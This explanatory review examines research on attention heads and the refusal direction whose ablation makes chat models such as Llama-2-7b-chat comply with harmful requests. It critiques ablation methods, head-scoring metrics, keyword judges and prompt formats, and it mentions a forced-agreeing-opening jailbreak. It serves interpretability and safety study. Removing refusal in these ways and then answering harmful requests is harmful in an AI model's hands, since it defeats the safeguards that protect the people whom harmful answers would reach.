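# Attention heads whose ablation disables refusal in language models

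## Attention heads, refusal, and how ablation is tested

Several studies report that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a few of its attention heads, and that disabling one or a few of these heads makes the model comply. Attention heads are small parallel units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In the most striking result, from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled a single head in Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered, rose from 0.04 to 0.64. Whether such an increase is evidence of a refusal mechanism or only of damage to the model depends on how the experimenters disabled the head and scored the replies.

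### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the type of network behind current chat models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds two things to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions in layer $l$, at token position $i$, as

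$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention block takes in the vectors at every position up to $i$, so this is where information moves between tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, uses only the vector at position $i$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

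An attention block contains several heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. If $X$ holds the residual-stream vectors, one row per token, a single head computes

$$h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) XW_V ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score for that pair. The softmax, with later tokens masked out, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head's result is the average of the value vectors under those weights. An output matrix $W_O$ then maps the result back into the residual stream. Queries and keys thus fix where the head attends; values and the output matrix fix what it writes.

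Textbooks usually describe the last step as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by $W_O$. McCormick (2025), quoting earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, points out that this is the same as letting each head add its own vector to the residual stream:

$$[h_1, \dots, h_n]\,W_O = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i W_O^{(i)} .$$

Llama-2-7b has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all, and head 2-26 means head 26 of layer 2. An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so an experimenter can delete one head's contribution and keep the rest. This is easy to get wrong in code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural-looking implementation that zeroes a slice of the block's output after $W_O$ has mixed the heads, so the zeroed values combine contributions from all of them.

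### Refusal as a trained behaviour

A model trained only to continue text has little tendency to refuse requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. Zhou and colleagues write the training objective as minimising $-\log p(R_\perp \mid x_H)$, where $x_H$ is a harmful request and $R_\perp$ is a rejection that typically contains a phrase such as "I cannot". The resulting refusals are highly formulaic. Arditi and colleagues observed that each model family opens its refusals with a handful of stock phrases, such as "I cannot" for Google's Gemma and "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" for Alibaba's Qwen.

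Because of this regularity, researchers can estimate the chance of refusal without generating a whole reply. They add up the probabilities that the model assigns to refusal-opening tokens at the first position of its answer. For Gemma 2B, the single token "I" was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions. Many methods for scoring heads use such first-token measurements, but these cover only the opening, and a model can begin with an apology and then answer anyway.

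### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues also looked for refusal in the residual stream itself. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the template tokens that sit between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer $l$ and each such position $i$ they subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

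From these candidates they kept one vector per model, the refusal direction. Removing it had to suppress refusal and barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts, while adding it to harmless prompts had to induce refusal. They removed the direction by subtracting from every residual-stream vector, at every layer and position, its component along the direction. Removing the direction lowered refusal on 100 harmful instructions in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

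Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Later findings, reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), make its meaning less clear. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, at the instruction's own tokens, from a refusal direction at the tokens that follow. Methods for computing the direction also vary. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) averages over prompts the model refused and prompts it did not refuse. This gives a different vector from grouping prompts by harmfulness whenever a model answers some harmful requests or declines some harmless ones.

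In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (September 2026), Reblitz-Richardson repeated the removal test across three model families. On a held-out set of harmful requests, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 0.575 to zero in Ai2's OLMo-3-7B and from 1.000 to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.900 to 0.475 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy on a moral-judgment test also fell from 0.75 to 0.604, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 0.747. The direction in Llama evidently represents more than refusal. Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of only one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from all layers, so the refusals that remained in Llama may partly reflect a weaker intervention.

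Two further results in the same work limit the single-direction account. When Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the refusal direction from OLMo's activations at one layer, instead of editing weights, refusal rose from 0.62 to 0.78. Of 100 requests, 33 switched to refusal and 17 to compliance, while subtracting five random directions switched none. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, no single direction removed refusal, and the best one that left the text coherent flipped 4% of refusals.

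Researchers studying attention heads use the refusal direction mainly for measurement. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, so they can compute how much of that vector lies along the refusal direction and rank the heads by that amount.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling a component to see which behaviour changes. Output ablation sets a head's output to zero or nearly zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, since a head's ordinary output may be far from it and the later layers were never trained with the head missing. Both *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) and *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for missing parts, warn that zeroing can push a model outside its normal range of activations. If the model then fails, the cause may be the unusual input to later layers as much as the loss of the head's contribution.

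Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. The choice of set therefore matters a great deal for refusal. Suppose a head writes the same signal on every harmful prompt and nothing on harmless ones. If the average covers only harmful prompts, mean ablation leaves the signal intact and the head looks irrelevant. If half the prompts are harmless, half the signal remains. Zhou and colleagues obtained their single-head result with another variant, uniform-attention ablation, which forces the head to attend equally to all earlier tokens while it still writes output.

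Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt, overwriting a chosen component's activations with the saved values, and observes how the answer changes. To study refusal, the prompts could be a harmful request and a harmless one in nearly the same words. The features they share, such as grammar and length, stay constant, so a change in the answer comes from the difference between the prompts.

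Copying a head's output from the harmless run into the harmful run tests whether its normal output is necessary for refusal, while copying its output from the harmful run into the harmless run tests whether that output is sufficient to trigger refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not equivalent. If refusal requires heads A and B together, overwriting either one in the harmful run stops refusal, but inserting either one alone into the harmless run does not trigger it. If A or B alone is enough, inserting either one triggers refusal, but overwriting only one has no effect, so an experimenter who ablates one head at a time may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

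Models do contain this sort of redundancy. Some heads contribute little until another head is disabled, then partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, leaving 0.3 visible. Ablating a single head can therefore understate its role. Locating a component also doesn't show that it is the best place to intervene. In its survey of earlier work, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites Hase and colleagues' finding that where patching places a fact in a language model does not predict which layer is best to edit.

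### Random heads and general ability

Ablating any part of a network may degrade it, and a degraded model may stop refusing for reasons unrelated to safety. To account for this, the experimenter runs a random-head control, ablating many random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected set, and checking whether the selected heads have a larger effect than the random sets.

The layer of the random heads matters, because damage near the input spreads through every later layer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of Qwen models, removing all attention from layer 0 broke the model's output, while removing it from layer 12 did not. A control that draws heads from anywhere in the network would therefore make a group of early heads look special just because they are early. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which studies models that process images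 and text, replaces each selected head with a random head from the same layer. It repeats this 20 times, or 250 times for two settings. More draws allow stronger evidence, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.05) with 20 draws and about 0.004 with 250. For a claim about one head in Llama-2-7b, the control could test every other head, since there are only 1,023.

Even if ablating selected heads has a larger effect than ablating random ones, this does not show that the selected heads specifically support the behaviour being studied. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports an example in GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. Ablating five heads chosen on one set of prompts affected copying on new prompts more than ablating random or layer-matched sets did (p = 0.001 against each, with 1,000 draws). But a test of whether ablation hurt copying more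 than an unrelated arithmetic task did not clearly distinguish the selected heads from random ones (p = 0.078 in the main run and 0.274 in a rerun).

For refusal, the equivalent of that second comparison is to test general ability before and after ablation. Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on models without the refusal direction and found an average drop below 1%. Some drops were larger, such as Qwen 7B's fall from 48.1 to 41.8 on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues think this is because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. A drop on a benchmark that overlaps with the behaviour under study therefore need not mean general damage.

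### Judging the replies

This literature mainly uses two kinds of judge. A keyword judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases, and one match anywhere counts as a refusal. The list in Arditi and colleagues has twelve phrases, including "I apologize" and "I can't". A classifier judge is a second model that labels the reply safe or unsafe. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, and reported both scores because the judges disagree on some replies.

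| Reply | Keyword judge | Classifier judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | refusal | safe |
| Harmful answer | compliance | unsafe |
| Refusal phrase, then a harmful answer | refusal | unsafe |
| Harmless correction with no refusal phrase | compliance | safe |
| Gibberish | compliance, unless a listed phrase occurs in it | usually safe |

The last row is the main risk for ablation studies, because disabling parts of a model can easily make it produce gibberish. A keyword judge counts gibberish as a successful jailbreak because it contains no apology. A classifier counts it as a safe reply because it contains nothing harmful, which can make a broken model look safe. Both methods can also make the opposite error. Keyword matching counts garbled text that repeats "I cannot" as a refusal, and a classifier may flag incoherent text as harmful if it repeats words from the request.

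*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* documents a case where keyword scoring counted nonsense as compliance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal score dropped to zero as soon as the experimenters removed attention from the first layer, but the replies were nonsense. With all attention removed, the model produced the same string for every prompt. In a later run on a 14-billion-parameter model, the experimenters added a ratio of distinct tokens to check coherence.

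Scores also depend on the test set-up. After removing the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, Arditi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 22.6% with the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rate changed little, from 79.2% with the prompt to 74.8% without it. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, the unmodified OLMo refused 25%, 57.5% or 62% of requests, depending on the request set and the prompt format. Sampling error adds further variation. With 100 requests, a common size for these tests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A gap of a few points between two heads, or between two papers, may therefore come from the set-up or sampling error rather than from the heads.

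## One head in Llama-2-7b-chat: the first single-head result

The rise from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat comes from the first half of a paper that Zhou and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented as an oral at ICLR 2025. For each harmful request, they disabled every head in turn, measured how much the model's prediction of the first answer token changed, and picked the head with the largest change. They then had the model answer the same request with that head disabled.

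### Making a head attend to everything equally

Most earlier studies disabled a head by setting its output to zero. For finer control, Zhou and colleagues multiplied one of the head's matrices by a very small number $\epsilon$, such as $10^{-5}$. The effect depends on the matrix.

The query and key matrices together produce the attention scores, so a factor on either one passes straight through to every score:

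$$\frac{(\epsilon XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} \;=\; \frac{(XW_Q)(\epsilon XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Scaling the query matrix and scaling the key matrix are therefore the same operation. Take a token at position $i$, which can attend to $i$ tokens including itself, with scores $z_1, \dots, z_i$. For small $\epsilon$, $e^{\epsilon z}$ is close to $1 + \epsilon z$, and the weight on token $j$ becomes

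$$\frac{e^{\epsilon z_j}}{\sum_k e^{\epsilon z_k}} \;\approx\; \frac{1+\epsilon z_j}{i+\epsilon\sum_k z_k} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{i} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0 .$$

Suppose the head, at the third token of a text, gives scores of 4, 0 and 0 to the three tokens it can attend to. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, the weights are 54.6/56.6, or about 0.96, on the first token and about 0.02 on each of the others. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the scores shrink to 0.00004, 0 and 0, and each token gets a weight of about one third. The factor has to be small, because at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the scores are 2, 0 and 0, and the weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 still clearly favour the first token. The attention maps that Zhou and colleagues plotted follow this pattern: uneven at 0.5, close to uniform at $10^{-3}$, and effectively uniform at $10^{-10}$. They also tried replacing a matrix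 with the mean over all heads. In head 2-26 this gave roughly similar maps, but the weights did not become equal, and changing the query matrix no longer had the same effect as changing the key matrix.

The value matrix works differently because it enters after the softmax. Scaling it by $\epsilon$ leaves the attention weights unchanged and multiplies the head's output by $\epsilon$, which amounts to output ablation.

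In the three-token example, if the value vectors are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the intact head computes about $0.96v_1 + 0.02v_2 + 0.02v_3$. After value scaling it computes nearly nothing. After uniform-attention ablation it computes $(v_1+v_2+v_3)/3$, so it still writes to the residual stream at ordinary strength, but what it writes is an average over every token it can see. It may even write more than before if $v_1$ is close to zero and the other two are large, because the intact head then contributes almost nothing and the ablated head contributes much more. Uniform-attention ablation therefore has two effects. It removes the head's selection of tokens, and it feeds later layers an average that they would not normally receive. Zhou and colleagues explain their results by the first effect, the head's failure to pick out the harmful part of the request.

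### Scoring a head by the next token

Generating a full reply for each of 1,024 ablated heads, for every request, would be expensive. The score that Zhou and colleagues devised, the Safety Head ImPortant Score or Ships, needs only one pass through the model per head. It compares the probabilities of the next token before and after the ablation. If $p$ is the intact model's distribution over all tokens $v$ for a harmful request $q$, and $p_{\setminus h}$ is the distribution with head $h$ ablated, then

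$$\mathrm{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\setminus h}\big) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p_{\setminus h}(v)} .$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the second assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under the first.

However, the KL divergence measures how far the prediction moved but doesn't show in which direction. Zhou and colleagues argue that removing a typical head should change little, because refusals of different harmful requests look much alike and language models have many redundant parts. If removing a head does shift the model away from its usual refusal, they infer that the shift is probably towards compliance.

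A high Ships score doesn't show that removing a head makes compliance more likely. Suppose the intact model opens its reply with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.85, and with "Sorry", "Sure" or an unrelated token with probability 0.05 each. Removing any one of three heads shifts 0.60 of the probability from "I" to another token: "Sure" for the first head, "Sorry" for the second and the unrelated token for the third. All three heads score 0.91, though compliance becomes more likely only when the first is removed. A head that weakens refusal can also get a substantial score. If a model refuses with probability 0.6 and complies with probability 0.4, and removing a head changes these to 0.95 and 0.05, that head scores 0.56.

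How often this happens depends on the model. Llama-2-7b-chat refuses nearly every request in these tests, so it can't become much more likely to refuse, and the inference is fairly safe in that respect. The inference is weaker for a model that already answers a quarter of the requests. The high refusal rate also doesn't rule out a shift to a different apology or to nonsense.

There is some direct evidence that a KL-based ranking mixes heads that support refusal with heads that work against it. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat with a different KL-based score, computed by patching activations between a prompt that the model refused and a rearranged version that it answered. They then zeroed the ten highest-ranked heads one at a time. This raised the attack success rate for some heads and lowered it for others,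 on all three of the datasets that Zhou and colleagues also used. Their prompts were jailbreaks, meaning prompts built to get past refusal, so the success rate had more room to fall than it does on plain requests. The proportion of high-scoring heads that work against refusal may well be lower in Zhou and colleagues' setting, but a high score alone does not show that a head supports refusal.

Scoring only the first token has better support, because safety training seems to act mostly at the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that most of the difference between a safety-trained model and its base model lies in the first few tokens of the reply. Starting the reply with a stock refusal phrase made even a model without safety training much less harmful. A first-token score therefore covers roughly the right part of the reply,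 though it may miss heads that matter only later.

None of this makes the attack success rate wrong, because Zhou and colleagues generated full replies with the chosen head ablated and judged those. If Ships picked a useless head, the measured effect would be smaller. The score's insensitivity to direction matters more when combined with the judge, because Ships gives the highest scores to heads whose removal most disrupts the prediction, and a judge that checks for missing apologies may count that disruption as compliance.

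### What they measured

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a chat model that its developers trained from the same base model, Llama-2-7b. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and *JailbreakBench* (2024). The full sets hold 520, 100 and 100 requests, by the count that Deng and colleagues give. Each reply ran to at most 128 tokens. For some runs Zhou and colleagues always took the most probable token, and for others they sampled from the five most probable. (The Zhou and colleagues slides for the conference describe the "Top-5" bars differently, as a random selection from the top five, but the paper is explicit that this is a decoding setting.)

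Ablating the top-scoring head with uniform attention raised the average attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.04 to 0.64, the sixteen-fold increase reported in the abstract. Vicuna's rate about doubled, from 0.27 to 0.55. The ratio makes the Llama result look stronger because the starting rate is so low. If it had started at 0.06, the same end point would be about an eleven-fold rise. The increases in percentage points, 60 for Llama and 28 for Vicuna, are a sounder basis for comparing the two models, and Llama's is still more than twice Vicuna's.

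Zhou and colleagues also ablated the two, three, four and five highest-scoring heads for each request. For Llama-2-7b-chat the attack success rate changed by the following amounts.

| Heads ablated per request | Uniform attention, MaliciousInstruct | Uniform attention, JailbreakBench | Value scaling, MaliciousInstruct | Value scaling, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.66 | +0.62 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
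| 2 | +0.28 | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.39 | +0.32 | +0.41 |
| 4 | +0.48 | +0.52 | +0.24 | +0.45 |
| 5 | +0.56 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +0.44 |

With one head, uniform attention has a far larger effect than value scaling. This fits poorly with the idea that only the loss of information matters, since value scaling also removes the head's information. Other heads may compensate when the head's output disappears, or the blurred average that uniform attention produces may cause some of the effect.

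In the second row, removing a second high-scoring head along with the first cuts the effect on MaliciousInstruct by more than half. If both heads simply supported refusal, removing both should not bring refusals back. Either removing the second head sometimes makes the model less compliant, or the replies begin to break down and the judge's filters, described below, reject them. Zhou and colleagues saw replies break down when they removed too many heads in their dataset-wide tests. They suggest that parts of the model tied to the prompt format may be responsible for the irregular pattern here. Value scaling, by contrast, has a larger effect with extra heads, and with three heads the two methods are about equally effective. The paper's claim that uniform attention consistently has the larger effect holds for a single head but not for every row of the table.

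In Vicuna, the number of heads made little difference. Applying uniform attention to one head raised the rate by 0.17 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.30 on JailbreakBench, and applying it to five raised the rate by 0.22 and 0.35.

### How much of the model 0.006% is

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the ablation changes only about 0.006% of the model's parameters, where earlier methods for weakening refusal changed about 5%. The figure is easy to check. Vectors in the residual stream of Llama-2-7b have 4,096 entries, and each of the 32 heads in a layer works with 4,096/32 = 128 dimensions. One head's query matrix is therefore 4,096 by 128, or 524,288 numbers. The whole model has about 6.74 billion parameters, so the share is

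$$\frac{524{,}288}{6.74 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.0078\% .$$

The published figure is slightly low but roughly right for one matrix. The paper gives it for the whole head, which has four matrices of that size (query, key, value, and its part of the output matrix). Together they make up about 0.031% of the model.

The small percentage fairly describes the intervention on any single request. But the head can change from request to request, so the 64% of harmful requests answered is not a result for one modified model. The percentage is also a poor measure of how mild the intervention is, because reducing a matrix to almost nothing is a drastic change, however small the matrix.

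### A new head for every request

This experiment uses the same request to select the head and to test it. Experimenters normally choose heads on one set of requests and measure the effect on another, to avoid picking heads whose effect is peculiar to the first set.

Choosing the best head separately for each request could produce a high attack success rate even if no head deserved to be called a safety head. Suppose that removing any one of the 1,024 heads would turn refusal into compliance for one request in a thousand, independently of the other heads. The chance that at least one head works for a given request would be $1 - 0.999^{1024}$, or about 0.64. Trying every head on every request and keeping the best result for each would give the same attack success rate that Zhou and colleagues reported.

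Zhou and colleagues chose the head by its Ships score before generating any reply, so they had one attempt per request rather than one for each of the model's 1,024 heads. The choice still depends partly on the result, since a head whose removal strongly changes the first token of a reply is already a good candidate for changing the rest of it. The experiment shows that for most harmful requests, removing a single head that can be found from the first token stops the ordinary refusal. It does not show whether the same head works for all of them. Later, they fixed one head, 2-26, for all requests and still saw a large effect in Llama-2-7b-chat, which rules out the extreme case for that model, in which every request depends on a different head.

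A random-head control would have to follow the same procedure, with a new random head from the chosen head's layer for each request.

### The prompt format

Llama-2-7b-chat learned to refuse in a chat format that surrounds the user's message with special markers. For the headline result, Zhou and colleagues instead put a plain query label before the request and a plain answer label after it. In other runs they gave the model the bare request. They mark the labelled format as "template" in their figures and once call it a chat template in the text, so readers could mistake it for the model's own.

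They used a common format to allow comparison between models and to avoid bringing in specific information that a model had learned about its own template. They also left out system prompts, since these can produce refusals by themselves. When Zhou and colleagues gave two base models with no safety training a prompt containing safety instructions and a few example conversations, the models answered almost no harmful requests (the highest rate was 0.05, for Llama-3-8B on JailbreakBench). An experimenter who includes such a prompt may therefore find the heads that process its instructions rather than those that carry the trained refusal.

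The argument is good for long safety instructions. It is weaker for the markers around the user's message, because the trained refusal may depend on them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that in distillation, the training of one model to imitate another, harmless examples eroded refusal faster when they used the chat template than when they did not. The experimenters hypothesize that the markers for roles and turns are closely tied to refusal, so training on them overwrites the connection. If so, testing the model with a generic layout leaves part of its refusal mechanism inactive before any head is removed, which makes refusal easier to disable.

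As a check, Zhou and colleagues also ran the official template, with Meta's one-line default system prompt describing a helpful assistant. The intact model then answered no harmful requests on any of the three datasets. Uniform-attention ablation of the safety head could raise the attack success rate to more than 0.3, so the effect remains in the format people use, at roughly half the size. This figure is a better guide to what one head does in a deployed Llama-2-7b-chat than 0.64, which is best read as the effect under weak prompting. Arditi and colleagues similarly found earlier that the system prompt matters a great deal for Llama-2 when they remove the refusal direction.

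Zhou and colleagues also gave the ablated model a harmful request after a stronger system prompt that told it in detail to stay harmless. In their examples, the model returned part of the system prompt instead of refusing or answering. They describe this as a crash caused by conflicting instructions. The intact model can handle a safety prompt followed by a harmful request, so these cases suggest that the ablation impairs more than the model's willingness to refuse. However, Zhou and colleagues picked the examples by hand and don't report how often this happens.

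### The keyword judge

Zhou and colleagues scored replies by searching for 41 refusal phrases, compared with the twelve that Arditi and colleagues used. Some are ordinary apologies, and others are words or phrases such as "illegal", "harmful", "responsible", "However" and "In fact". They built the longer list by reading replies from ablated models, whose style had changed, and adding the phrases they found. They also found many repetitive or very short replies, so they counted a reply as harmless if it repeated a string a set number of times or was shorter than 32 tokens.

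These choices mostly make the measured effect smaller. A harmful answer that contains "however" anywhere counts as a refusal. The filters remove the crudest gibberish. The remaining text is neither repetitive nor short and contains none of the 41 phrases. It may be a harmful answer, a restatement of the request, a vague and harmless paragraph, or a reply on another subject.

Keyword judges often disagree with human readers. For *JailbreakBench*, three experts labelled 200 pairs of jailbreak prompts and replies, and the benchmark's developers added 100 harmless examples from another test set. A keyword judge agreed with the labels on only 56.0% of the combined 300 examples. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 62.0% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4. Most of the keyword judge's errors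 were safe replies counted as successful attacks. It made this mistake on 53.2% of the replies that humans considered safe, and it missed 13.2% of the real successes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) also notes errors in both directions for its own 30-phrase judge.

These error rates don't carry over to Zhou and colleagues' numbers, because a judge that wrongly flagged half of all safe replies could not have given the intact Llama-2-7b-chat a rate of 0.04. At most four in a hundred of the intact model's replies can have been false alarms, presumably because it refuses in stock phrases that any list of refusal phrases will catch. The judge's accuracy on the ablated model's replies is unknown, and Zhou and colleagues report that these replies have a different style. The measured rise could therefore partly reflect a change in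 wording rather than behaviour. Human labels on a sample of the ablated model's replies would show how much.

### Correcting an answer midway

A chat model sometimes starts to comply with a harmful request, then writes "however" or "but" and refuses. Zhou and colleagues tested whether ablation also weakens this ability in Llama-2-7b-chat. They used a simple, known jailbreak in which the model is made to begin its reply with a short agreeing phrase and then continues. The attack success rates were as follows.

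| Condition | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opening, intact model | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing opening, uniform attention | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Agreeing opening, value scaling | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Uniform attention alone | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Value scaling alone | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The intact model recovered from the forced opening in more than half of cases, compared with about a quarter to a third under uniform-attention ablation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads contribute to correction as well as to outright refusal.

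The comparison also bears on the worry about first-token scores, because it shows that the head influences more than the reply's opening words. With those words fixed in advance, removing the head still added 29 to 40 percentage points, while value scaling added only four or five.

The keyword judge makes this test slightly less reliable. Its list includes "however", so it counts a reply as a refusal whether the reply uses that word to turn back to refusing or uses it in passing while complying. It is also somewhat unclear which head the test used. It was probably a single head fixed for the whole dataset, because that fits the rates for ablation alone on MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench better than heads chosen separately for each request.

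## Searching for groups of heads across a whole dataset

A head that matters for one harmful request may not matter for the next, so a head is a good candidate for part of the model's refusal mechanism only if it matters for most of them. Zhou and colleagues looked for such heads in the second half of their paper. They scored each head by how much ablating it changes the model's activations over a whole dataset of harmful requests, used the scores to build small groups of heads, and ablated the same group for every request.

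### A score for the whole dataset

The query-level score compares next-token predictions for a single request. The dataset-level version, called generalized Ships, uses the residual stream after the last layer, where the effects of all heads have accumulated. Zhou and colleagues collect one vector per harmful request, presumably at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. These vectors are the rows of a matrix $M$, which has 4,096 columns for Llama-2-7b-chat.

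A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three factors:

$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in activation space, sorted by how much of the data they account for, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. Each column of $U$ contains one number per request, the relative strength of that request's activation along the corresponding direction. Zhou and colleagues keep the first $r$ columns of $U$ because these capture the most prominent features.

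They then ablate a head $h$, run the same requests again and decompose the new matrix in the same way. Each set of $r$ columns spans an $r$-dimensional subspace, and the score is the sum of the principal angles between the two subspaces:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q_H, h) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \phi_k, \qquad \phi_k = \cos^{-1}\!\big(\sigma_k(U_r^{\top}\tilde{U}_r)\big).$$

Here $Q_H$ is the set of harmful requests, $U_r$ holds the $r$ columns from the intact model, $\tilde{U}_r$ holds those from the ablated model, and $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of their product.

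With $r = 1$, both subspaces are lines, and the score is the angle between them. For example, with four requests, the leading column of $U$ might be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the intact model, where all four requests lie equally strongly along the leading direction, and (1, 0, 0, 0) after the ablation, where one request dominates. The dot product of the two columns is 0.5, so the angle is 60 degrees. If the ablation had not changed the column, the angle would be zero. With $r = 2$ there are two angles to add, so cosines of 0.5 and 0.9 would give 60 + 26 = 86 degrees. $r$ has to stay well below the number of requests. With 100 requests and $r = 100$, the columns would span the entire 100-dimensional space before and after any ablation, so every head would score zero.

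The score can miss a change that affects all requests alike, because the columns of $U$ describe how the requests compare with one another. Suppose every harmful request produced the same activation in the intact model, leading to refusal, and every request produced the same new activation after an ablation, leading to compliance. The entries of the leading column of $U$ would all be equal in both cases, so the score would be zero although the model's behaviour had reversed. Real activations vary between requests, so this never happens exactly, but a head is easier to detect if removing it affects some requests much more than others. The dimensions that Zhou and colleagues give for $U$ imply that the requests are the rows of $M$. Stacking them as columns would remove the problem, because the left singular vectors would then be directions in activation space.

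Like the query-level score, this score measures the size of a change but not its direction. Both weaknesses could make the search overlook a head or pick a useless one, but they can't inflate the attack success rates, which are again measured on full replies.

### Sahara, a greedy search

Heads may work together, so the three heads with the highest individual scores are not necessarily the best group of three. Llama-2-7b-chat has 178,433,024 possible groups of three heads, far too many to try. In their conference slides, Zhou and colleagues describe choosing the best combination as an NP problem that only allows approximate solutions.

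Their approximation is the Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm, or Sahara, which adds one head at a time. It starts with an empty group. In each round it takes every head in the model in turn, ablates that head together with the heads already in the group, and computes the generalized Ships score of the joint ablation. The head with the highest joint score joins the group:

$$G_0 = \varnothing, \qquad G_s = G_{s-1} \cup \Big\{ \arg\max_{h}\ \mathrm{Ships}\big(Q_H,\, G_{s-1} \cup \{h\}\big) \Big\}.$$

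Three rounds over 1,024 heads require 3,072 scores, and five rounds, the usual upper limit in the paper, require 5,120. Each score covers the whole dataset, so for 100 requests three rounds take 307,200 passes through the model.

Rescoring all heads in every round can find backup heads that a single ranking would miss. A head that becomes active only after another is ablated will score low in the first round and high once the other is in the group. But the search never revisits a choice, and it can still miss two heads that back each other up from the start, because neither scores high unless the other is already in the group.

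Zhou and colleagues also assume that attention heads cooperate only with other heads. They never test combinations of heads and MLP neurons, although the MLPs may well turn the information the heads gather into a refusal.

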